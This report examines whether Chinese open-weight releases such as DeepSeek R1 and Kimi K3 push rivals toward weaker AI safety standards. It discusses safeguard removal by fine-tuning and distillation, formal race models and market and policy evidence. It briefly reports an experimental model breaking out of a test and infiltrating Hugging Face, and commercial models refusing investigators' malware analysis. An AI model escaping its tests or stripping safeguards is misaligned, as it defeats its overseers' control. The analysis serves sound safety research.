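# Chinese open-weight AI models and the question of a race to the bottom in safety standards

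## Open-weight models, safety standards and what a race to the bottom would be

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service. The leading American companies keep their strongest models closed, while Chinese companies have mostly published the weights of theirs. Since January 2025, when the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek published its R1 model, they have released a series of open-weight models close to the frontier, the most capable models in existence at a given time.

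These releases have set off a dispute about safety. A company that serves a closed model can filter requests and cut off users who abuse it, but it gives up most of that control if it publishes the weights. Many people argue that when a company publishes a strong model's weights, other companies and governments come under pressure to relax their own rules, leading to a race to the bottom. Others reply that talk of a race is an excuse for deregulation, or that standards are rising. Both sides use "open", "standard" and "race" loosely, so these terms need to be defined first.

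### What a developer publishes

A language model consists of some code and a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model produces in response to an input. Kimi K2, which the start-up Moonshot AI published in July 2025, has one trillion parameters, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford survey of Chinese open-weight models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). Anyone who has the weights, the code that runs them and enough computing power can run the model without further help from its developer.

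The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, describes a scale of options for releasing a model. At the closed end, the developer lets nobody else use the model. The next options, in order of increasing openness, are an app, an interface through which other people's programs can send requests, and a service for fine-tuning (training a model further for a particular purpose) on the developer's servers. Publishing the weights comes next, and it matters here because every earlier option keeps the model on the developer's machines. A few developers go further and publish their training data and training code.

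People often call open-weight models "open source", which is inaccurate for most of them. Open-source software comes with source code that programmers can read and use to rebuild the program. Weights do not allow this. Even the creators of a large model struggle to repeat a training run reliably, as the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* points out. The Initiative therefore asks for the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meinhardt and colleagues list weights, architecture and code as open for four prominent Chinese model families (DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5), but not training data. Outsiders can test and retrain these models, but they cannot check what data the models were trained on.

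R1 and GLM-4.5 are released under the MIT License and Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, both of which allow broad use, modification and redistribution. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 adds an attribution requirement that applies only to products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

### Which safeguards survive a download

Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a model. Developers train some of them into the model, and the company that serves it runs the rest outside the model. Anyone who downloads the weights gets only the trained safeguards.

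The main trained safeguard is refusal. Developers train a model on examples of harmful requests and suitable responses until it declines such requests on its own. Safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after an open-weight model is released, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo this training, and an attacker can get the model itself to write those examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens it by accident. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

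It is less clear how many people can exploit this. The largest models take substantial computing power to run and more to retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. But they also observe that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. Whether misuse stays concentrated probably depends on the size of the model and on whether anyone will host the altered copy.

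Releasing a model's weights weakens filters more than it weakens refusals. On a closed service, separate programs screen each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. A developer can publish these filters with the weights, which helps people who choose to use them, but anyone running their own copy can leave them out. Monitoring and account bans are impossible on downloaded copies, because the developer doesn't know who is running them and can't see their traffic.

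A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found the new version excessively sycophantic and prone to encourage self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025 and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

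Some control over open-weight models shifts from the developer to the services that host them. Many users reach these models through hosting companies, which can filter, monitor and ban much as a closed developer does. Sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can take down a dangerous version, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers. A determined misuser can switch hosts or keep a private copy.

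Filtering dangerous material out of the training data holds up better than other safeguards because it leaves less knowledge in the weights for an attacker to bring out. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering resisted malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. But Casper and colleagues note that one attempt at filtering, on gpt-oss, was ineffective, and they doubt how far the method can go in a field like hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt.

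Attackers still get past closed models' safeguards at a high rate, though the developer has the advantage of being able to respond. Removing safeguards also has legitimate uses. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, describes what happened in the summer of 2026 after an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test and infiltrated Hugging Face. The company's investigators first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and then used a Chinese open-weight model.

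Keeping a model's weights secret also doesn't fully prevent others from copying its abilities. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of prompts to another model, usually a stronger one, collects the answers, often with the reasoning that led to them, and trains its own model to produce the same. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. These imitate R1's reasoning and cost less to run. Distillation requires access only to a model's answers, so it can work on closed models too. The new model learns from whatever those answers contain, so a developer who collects no refusals may pass on the stronger model's abilities without its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Tse and colleagues list distillation among the methods that a downstream user can use against a model's safeguards.

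### The Chinese releases, their users and the reasons for them

Meinhardt and colleagues are the source for the 2025 dates below, Lim and Wen's *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (2026) for Kimi K3, and Tse and colleagues for GLM-5.3.

- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers
- 29 April 2025: Alibaba's Qwen3, a family of models from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters
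- June 2025: Baidu's Ernie 4.5, the company's turn away from a closed-model strategy
- 11 July 2025: Moonshot AI's Kimi K2
- 28 July 2025: Z.ai's GLM-4.5
- 1 December 2025: DeepSeek-V3.2
- 17 July 2026: Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai
- 14 August 2026: Z.ai's release statement for GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners tested before the company published the weights

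In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. This capability gap varies by type of task, as do the safeguards of the 2026 models.

Nobody has a full count of who uses downloaded models, but OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach models from dozens of companies, offers a partial one. According to its *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models accounted for 78% of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 31% in the first week of December 2025. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech) reports in *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) that seven of the platform's ten biggest open-weight developers are Chinese, and that those seven account for 83% of open-weight tokens. The shift is milder in science. In *Who Uses Open-Weight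 Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and found that, among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single model family, 44% used an open-weight one. About 60% of those used a Chinese model.

The token figures somewhat overstate how well the open models are doing. Software agents, which repeatedly send the same files and instructions back to a model, produced 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November but only 21% of its requests. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026) notes that the platform also misses traffic on companies' own services and consumer apps. Closed models still receive nearly three-quarters of customer spending on OpenRouter. If closed developers relax their safety rules because they are losing business, this evidence suggests that the loss is much larger in volume than in revenue.

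Chinese developers have several reasons to give their models away, and more than one is related to the shortage of chips. In October 2022 the American government restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China. Developers there focused on designs that need less computing, especially the "mixture of experts", which uses only part of the model for each token. Kimi K2, for example, uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token. Much of the appeal of such models is that they are cheap for other people to run. DeepSeek and Z.ai also have no big cloud business of their own and appear to rely on deployments on other companies' machines, which open weights make easy.

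Open release is also, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, a way for researchers at these companies to gain credibility in the international AI community. The companies hope to make money from it too. Alibaba's free Qwen models lead users towards its paid cloud, and Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its flagship model. It is still uncertain how profitable such strategies will be.

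The Chinese state has favoured open technology since at least its 2017 AI plan, and Xi Jinping promised support for open-source models and for AI as an "international public good" at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. But DeepSeek seems to have reached its breakthrough with little or no direct state support, and the government has mostly helped open models by creating favourable conditions, with few direct subsidies. Meinhardt and colleagues add that a serious accident could quickly turn the government against open release.

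None of these motives depends on weak safeguards. Chinese developers publish weights for other reasons and accept losing control over how the models are used as a side effect. A race to the bottom is still a concern, because a release can put pressure on rivals regardless of what its developer intended.

### What counts as a safety standard

A safety standard is a rule or settled practice on testing, safeguards or release. Companies set some and governments set others.

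A company usually writes its standards into a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Tse and colleagues offer a template for open-weight developers that sorts models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for staged or restricted access, and a red zone in which the developer suspends release. They want an open-weight model to count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because it runs without the developer's filters or monitoring. A company's settled practice also counts as a standard. Z.ai's decision to let security partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights is stricter than plain release, but it becomes a standard only if the company does the same with later models or commits to doing so.

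Governments set standards by law, by order or through official guidance. The European Union's AI Act comes with a voluntary Code of Practice. For general-purpose models that pose what the law calls systemic risk, including open-weight ones, the code covers model evaluation, adversarial testing, the reporting of serious incidents and cybersecurity. China has its own controls, including guidance from a national standards committee that open-source developers should specify prohibited uses. A government can lower a standard without repealing it by postponing a duty, exempting a class of models or stopping enforcement.

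A model's safeguards can weaken even if the company's rules stay the same. A new model may refuse fewer harmful requests than the last one, perhaps because of poor training. Danger can also grow under an unchanged rule when models become more capable. Some standards depend on how a model compares with others. Tse and colleagues recommend the heaviest testing for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models and light measures for those well below them. Under a rule like that, the requirements for a given open model become lighter whenever the best closed models improve, even though the rule's text does not change.

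### What would make it a race to the bottom

In a race to the bottom, each party lowers its standard because a rival's is lower, which gives others reason to lower theirs. The idea comes from American company law. In a 1933 opinion the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis described states competing to attract corporations by loosening the rules on them. Scholars later applied the idea to environmental and consumer protection. *Exporting Regulatory Standards* gives the usual reasoning that strict standards raise production costs, which weakens a country's firms in world markets, so governments relax the standards to keep or attract business.

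Under this definition, a company that copies a laxer rival starts a race only if its move prompts another company to react. A safety standard must also fall, which is doubtful in Baidu's case. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but in 2025 the success of open models put pressure on other developers to follow, and Baidu published the weights of Ernie 4.5. Competition was probably the cause, and users could now remove the model's safeguards. But Baidu seems to have kept its earlier models closed for business reasons rather than for safety.

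In a race for capability, the parties compete to build the strongest model first, and their safety standards may fall, hold or rise as they do. Donald Trump was describing this kind of race when he said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". It can become a race to the bottom, because testing takes time and a company in a hurry may cut it short, but a claim that this has happened needs separate evidence.

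Regulatory chill is the failure to adopt or raise a standard for fear of losing ground to rivals. The term comes from environmental policy, where critics worried that governments would leave weak rules in place to keep investors from moving abroad. A possible AI example dates from September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development. Lim and Wen report that Trump suggested slowing down would benefit China. If fear of China decided the matter, this was regulatory chill, because no existing standard was weakened, but a stricter one was not adopted. Chill is hard to prove because a rule that nobody adopted leaves few traces beyond drafts, abandoned bills and the reasons officials gave at the time.

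Research on older industries suggests that competition does not necessarily drive standards down. Holzinger and Sommerer, in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, compared environmental standards in 24 countries from 1970 to 2005 and found a clear race to the top, with governments seeking common rules when they expected competition. But the law professor Engel surveyed environmental regulators in American states and concluded that many states do relax their standards and that the race to the bottom is real. Aisbett and Silberberger, in *Tariff liberalization and product standards*, argue that standards might rise under competition because governments can use them to keep foreign goods out. They also note that there is little evidence either way. The European result may partly reflect the role of the European Union, through which governments could agree on rules that bound their competitors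 too. The United States and China have no such body between them, so the finding of a race to the top is harder to apply to AI.

Whether a given episode belongs to a race to the bottom therefore depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Did a developer release a near-frontier model with weaker safeguards than its rivals'?
2. Did another company or a government then lower a safety standard?
3. Was the release the reason?
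4. Did that lowering lead others to lower theirs?

If only the first two answers are yes, the timing may be a coincidence. If the release was also the reason, a Chinese model has led someone to weaken or drop a safety standard, which is serious, but the process may stop there. It is a race to the bottom only if all four answers are yes. If a government or company dropped a plan for a stricter standard and kept the old one, that is a chilling effect.

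Cause will usually be the hardest to establish. A politician who always disliked a rule may cite a Chinese model as the reason for scrapping it, and a company may blame rivals for a change it wanted in order to save money. Stated reasons are therefore weak evidence by themselves. They are more convincing if the politician or company defended the standard until the model was released, and less convincing if the plan to drop the standard predates the model.

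## How a rival's open release could lower safety standards

People who say that Chinese open-weight releases lower safety standards elsewhere have at least three mechanisms in mind. First, a free model takes customers from companies that pay for safeguards, and those companies cut them to save money (the price route). Second, a company or regulator drops a safeguard because the people it would stop can already get an equally capable model without safeguards (the marginal-risk route). Third, officials weaken or abandon rules because they fear handing the lead to China (the political route). One release could start all three, but each needs its own evidence.

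### How the three routes work

A closed developer has to charge enough to cover research, training, testing and monitoring. A company that hosts another developer's open weights pays nothing for training and can leave out the filters. Competition among hosts keeps the price close to the cost of renting chips. To match this price, a closed developer could employ fewer testers, run cheaper filters or review fewer accounts.

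Safeguards cost money. Testing also delays a launch, and a model that refuses a legitimate request may lose the user to another model, as happened with the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. Losing such users puts pressure on developers to loosen refusal training, even if both models cost the same.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a month ask a closed model for help with a cyberattack and its safeguards stop 90 of them. If no other model can help, the safeguards prevent 90 attempts, but if an equally capable open model appears and 60 of the 90 switch to it, they prevent only 30. The safeguards still cost as much and turn away as many legitimate users, so the developer may reasonably decide that cheaper safeguards are enough.

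This reasoning is often sound, since refusing to repeat what is in every textbook protects nobody. But it holds only if the open model is as good at the particular dangerous task, and similar average benchmark scores don't establish that. The 30 people who stay also matter, and there may be many like them, since casual misusers often won't bother to switch.

The baseline risk also rises with every release. If each new model adds 5% to the existing risk, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet after ten releases the risk has grown by 63%. Two developers can also each justify dropping a safeguard on the grounds that the other has none. Each is right that its own safeguard would do little alone, but if both kept theirs, the safeguards would stop people from misusing the models. Some companies, including OpenAI, have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks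 as competitor clauses, which tie a company's duties to what its rivals do.

A single careless developer can change the baseline for everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses this problem as the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious party may determine the outcome when many parties can each act alone. The paper is about superintelligence, but the point fits open weights well, because one publication is enough and nobody can recall it. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to publish, the chance that at least one would publish it would be about 65%.

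Marginal-risk reasoning can also raise standards. A developer whose open model would be the first to offer some dangerous ability cannot cite an existing equivalent, so it has to account for all of the added risk.

The political route depends on what officials believe. They can try a strong Chinese release for themselves and see that the American lead is short. An official who also thinks that rules slow companies down then has a reason to weaken a rule or shelve a planned one, even if the rule places little burden on companies.

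### A model of the race

The best-known formal account of how competition erodes safety comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model describes them with a few quantities:

- Capability, *c*, is how good a team is at building AI. It lies between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- Safety, *s*, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the probability that the team's AI works without causing a disaster.
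- The score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest score wins.
- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing to another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it minds a disaster).

Everyone gets a payoff of 0 if there is a disaster. If the winner's AI works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. The winner's safety level, *s*, is the probability that its AI works, so the winner's expected payoff is *s* and each loser's is (1 − *e*)*s*.

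Suppose an American team has a capability of 0.9 and a Chinese team has 0.5, a lead of 0.4. Enmity is 0.8, and both teams know all these numbers. If the American team chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.9 − 0.6, or 0.3. The Chinese team can beat that by setting its own safety just below 0.2. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.2, compared with 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12, if it stayed behind. So it cuts its precautions and wins, with a chance of disaster slightly above 80%.

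If the American team instead chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.4. The Chinese team would have to set its safety level below 0.1 to win, for a payoff of just under 0.1. Staying behind is worth 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, so it no longer gains by overtaking. A safety level of 0.5 is therefore the highest the American team can choose and still win, and it leaves an even chance of disaster.

In general, the second team gets *s* minus the lead if it overtakes and (1 − *e*) × *s* if it does not. These are equal when *s* is the lead divided by enmity, so the leader chooses that value, up to the maximum of 1.

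| Lead | Leader's safety at enmity 0.8 | Leader's safety at enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Neither team in this example wants a disaster. The American team would prefer to be careful, but it takes risks because more caution would let a less careful rival win.

### What an open release changes in the model

The model does not explicitly represent publishing weights, but a release could change several of its quantities, most obviously the lead. A team that downloads a strong AI model, or reads how its developer trained it, can skip part of the work. If this raises the second team's capability from 0.5 to 0.7, the lead falls to 0.2 and the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

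An open release lowers the leader's precautions only if the second team gains capability from it. Publishing its own model doesn't make the second team more capable, so the leader's choice stays the same. An American leader would have cut its precautions just as far if the Chinese team had built the same model and kept it closed. In this model of the race, much of the pressure that people attribute to openness comes from Chinese capability.

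Openness can raise the risk of disaster by bringing in more competitors. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average disaster risk of 59% for two teams and 79% for five when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.8. The risk rises because more teams make a close contest at the top more likely.

A release also reveals how capable an AI model is, since anyone can test it. In the formal model of the race, this knowledge raises the risk of disaster. In the same example, the risk is 37.5% when the two teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, and 59% when they know both, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions sharply.

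However, a release might also reduce enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology as one way to do this. If a release halved both the lead and the enmity in the example, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) work out a related case in which companies agree in advance that the winner will donate part of its profits. If they pledge half their profits and regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.8 has the same effect as one of 0.5 under the paper's formula. A leader with a lead of 0.4 then raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.8. A free model might have a similar but weaker effect, because it limits how much the winner can charge.

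In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom expected the near-term effects of openness to be mostly good. He worried that at a later stage, openness about code, science and possibly capability could make the race so close that nobody could win while using a safety method that delays development or reduces performance. Openness about safety techniques seemed good to him at both stages. By this reasoning, a Chinese developer that publishes its safety methods along with its weights could offset some of the harm, although the net effect is hard to estimate.

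### What the model leaves out

The theoretical model covers a single race with one prize, but AI companies release new systems every few months and can recover from a loss. According to a Lowy Institute commentary, Chinese developers are in close pursuit, but the race has no clear finish line.

The model also includes only disasters that the winner's AI causes. It can therefore represent a leader that cuts corners on safety under pressure, but not the direct harm from a follower's release. This leaves out the main worry about open weights, which is that someone will misuse an AI system that may well be in second or third place.

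*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, from a pause to full speed. The danger, which both firms share, grows as the best model moves further beyond what safety research can handle. At intermediate levels of danger there are two stable outcomes, one in which both firms race and one in which both hold back. Which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research favours holding back, but even very fast research does not remove the racing outcome.

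The result about information may also reverse when the race is repeated. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of recent race models, reports that holding back is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. Firms that can test one another's models may find it easier to trust a mutual slowdown, and open weights make such testing simple.

Customers could also punish a careless developer. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers that skip precautions risk exposure, after which nobody uses their products. Suppose the market is worth 10 in each round, a safe developer spends 1 on precautions, and an unsafe one works 1.5 times as fast and wins a proportionally larger share. If exposure never happens, the unsafe developer earns 6 and the safe one 3. Once the chance of exposure passes 25%, the safe developer earns more on average. Open weights make exposure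 more likely because outsiders can examine the model. But the punishment may fail, since people can keep using a copy they have downloaded, and the lack of safeguards will appeal to anyone who wanted a model without them.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such races in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which 338 participants played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff but raised their own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

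The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, players chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so, which is the reaction a race to the bottom requires. Players who were ahead tended to be more careful, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Because the setback hit only the player who took the risk, the experiment provides little evidence about disasters that everyone shares. It makes it more plausible that companies would copy a careless rival, but companies answer to boards, lawyers and regulators, so they may behave differently from the players.

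### Prices and customers after R1 and Kimi K3

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares how share prices moved after the releases of R1 and Kimi K3. The two models were about equally close to the frontier on release but priced very differently. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Moonshot charged $15 for Kimi K3, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 produced far more text per answer than most models, so a standard set of tests cost only 29% less with K3 than with Sol.

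| Change in price | 24–27 January 2025 (R1) | 15–17 July 2026 (Kimi K3) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | no data | −35.1% |

After R1, investors seem to have feared that AI would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost the most. After Kimi K3, two other Chinese developers of open-weight models had the largest losses in the comparison. Taboga warns against reading these figures as effects of the releases, because company earnings and other news moved prices on the same days. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where trading may be thin. Moonshot had scheduled but not yet released K3's weights, so investors were reacting to the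 prospect of an open model.

If the figures are any guide, price pressure on safety standards should be strongest among Chinese developers, who sell similar products to similar customers. But a month after its shares fell by a third, Z.ai decided to have GLM-5.3 tested before release, which does not fit that expectation.

The closed models of four American companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, fell from 64% of weekly tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Their weekly traffic still rose from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens, because total traffic on OpenRouter grew about a hundredfold. A company whose sales are growing this fast is under less pressure to save money on safeguards than one would expect from its falling share.

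Taboga explains why not every customer switches to free weights. Most buyers want a working service, which includes tools, search, enough computing power and technical support. Moonshot itself had to pause new subscriptions within days of launching K3 because it could not meet demand. Switching models also takes work because a company has to rebuild the connections between the model and its own software. Still, the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

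The study does not measure spending on safety, so it can show only whether the commercial pressure exists. The responses it records could push standards either way. Some American companies published open-weight models of their own, giving up the safeguards that run outside a model. Others rushed out new products, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 only days after K3 appeared. Rushing could shorten testing, but some commentators suspect, though nobody has confirmed, that American companies keep finished models in reserve, in which case the tests may already have been complete.

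Closed companies also sell trust. Banks, hospitals and public bodies need audits, secure data handling and a supplier they can hold liable, none of which come with a downloaded model. This gives closed companies a commercial reason to keep some safeguards, but mainly those that protect their customers. A bank will pay to keep its records private but has much less reason to pay for a filter that stops a stranger from getting help with a biological weapon. Price competition therefore most plausibly weakens the safeguards that protect third parties, which are the ones at the centre of the dispute over open weights.

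### Competition between governments

The political route resembles an argument about company law that goes back to Brandeis. The law professor William Cary developed the modern version in 1974. Delaware drew much of its revenue from companies that registered there, and Cary argued that the state attracted them with laws that favoured managers over shareholders, which pushed other states to do the same. Ralph Winter, another legal scholar, replied that investors would pay less for shares in companies governed by laws that hurt shareholders, so managers had a reason to avoid such laws.

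Richard Revesz argued in 1992 that competition between states need not produce bad pollution rules. A state with lax rules gains industry but its residents breathe dirtier air, so its government has reason to weigh one against the other. If the federal government fixed the pollution standard, states might compete on something else, such as taxes. The argument depends on those who gain from a lax rule also bearing most of the harm. AI fits this condition poorly, because people anywhere can misuse a model released under one country's rules.

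In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel showed how trade can raise standards. California set strict limits on car exhaust, and carmakers had to meet them to sell in such a large market. They then had less reason to oppose strict limits elsewhere, and some German makers favoured them in Europe. This mechanism depends on a government being able to keep a product out of its market. A government can block an app or a hosting service, but it has little control over weights that people have already downloaded. A developer that gives its weights away also loses no sales when a country bans them, though it may lose cloud customers and influence.

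Research on environmental rules suggests that governments overestimate the economic harm of strict rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who found that the effects on competitiveness are generally small and that rules can encourage cleaner inventions. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed rules can lead to innovations that repay part or all of the cost of complying. Such overestimates may help explain why Engel found American states relaxing their rules even though the losses they feared were probably modest. However, a few months' delay might hurt an AI company more than a steel mill, so the finding may not fully apply to AI.

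### Whether the race story does the deregulating

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that the United States and China are competing and asks whether deregulation would help either of them. He calls the belief that it would the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes its three expected benefits, which are a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, which counts against a lasting lead. On innovation, Abiri argues that clear rules can speed up development and that uncertainty about liability slows it down. On security, he argues that deregulation spreads the means for propaganda and biological weapons, and eventually leads countries to deploy systems they cannot control. If both governments deregulate, both lose their safeguards and neither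 secures a lead.

If abilities spread within months, a country gains little by giving up safety to stay ahead. But fast spread also means that an unguarded equivalent of any guarded model will soon exist, which is the premise of the marginal-risk route. Someone who accepts Abiri's evidence about the lead could still conclude that safeguards on American models achieve less and less.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance. He writes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Some of these people probably believe it, but many also stand to gain from looser rules or government contracts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a similar argument, that the existing race to human-level AI is mainly between American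 companies.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, notes that China's AI+ plan concentrates on spreading AI through industry and does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence. It also notes that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led race would require.

Americans were arguing that restrictions on AI would help China before R1 was released, as two examples in the article show. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". Chinese open-weight models near the frontier therefore cannot have given rise to the argument, though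 they may have made it more persuasive.

Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about Beijing's aims, Chinese releases could still lower safety standards. A company that loses customers to a free model has the same problem whether or not the Chinese government wants superintelligence, and a safeguard that people can easily get around is just as weak. The historian Ferguson (2026) sees two races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and says neither is meaningfully regulated. The race between companies would be enough to lower standards through the price and marginal-risk routes. Rendall and colleagues, who largely share Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubts, think China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

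Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection is strongest against the political route, because there it offers another explanation for the same events. If the story of a race is what weakens rules, they should fall when governments change or lobbying increases, whether or not a strong Chinese model has just appeared. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek published R1, and the White House adviser David Sacks then cited R1 as proof that the revocation had been right. That sequence fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation better than the political route.

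## DeepSeek R1 and American AI policy in 2025

DeepSeek published R1 on the day Donald Trump returned to the White House, and over the next eleven months his administration tried several times to loosen American rules on AI. Judging whether R1 caused any of these efforts requires looking at what officials had already promised and what reasons they gave.

### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1", the reasoning model OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. It published the weights, a technical report and six smaller distilled models, and allowed anyone to train other models on R1's outputs.

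Part of the surprise was the method. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without showing it any human examples of good reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked which were right. Training then made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, in proportion to a quantity called the advantage:

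advantage = (the answer's score − the group's mean score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so a right answer counts for more when right answers are rare. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek then produced R1 using examples of readable reasoning and further training.

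The reported cost of less than $6 million was the bigger shock. Meyer (2025) points out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. On 27 January, Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any American company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*.

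Dario Amodei thought people were overreacting to R1. He told ChinaTalk that the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year and that R1 was on that trend, though it was new for a Chinese company to reach that point. He called the open weights "mostly" a red herring and said his case for tighter chip controls would have been almost the same if DeepSeek had kept R1 closed.

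### What the early safety tests found

DeepSeek's first paper on R1 contained no safety evaluation. In a later version that includes one, the company rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with the GPT-4o of May 2024. The rating improves when DeepSeek adds the risk controls used on its own service. DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid unsafe answers, using 106,000 labelled examples, but it applied these safety rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier model built on the same base. Training the model to reason may therefore have weakened its refusals.

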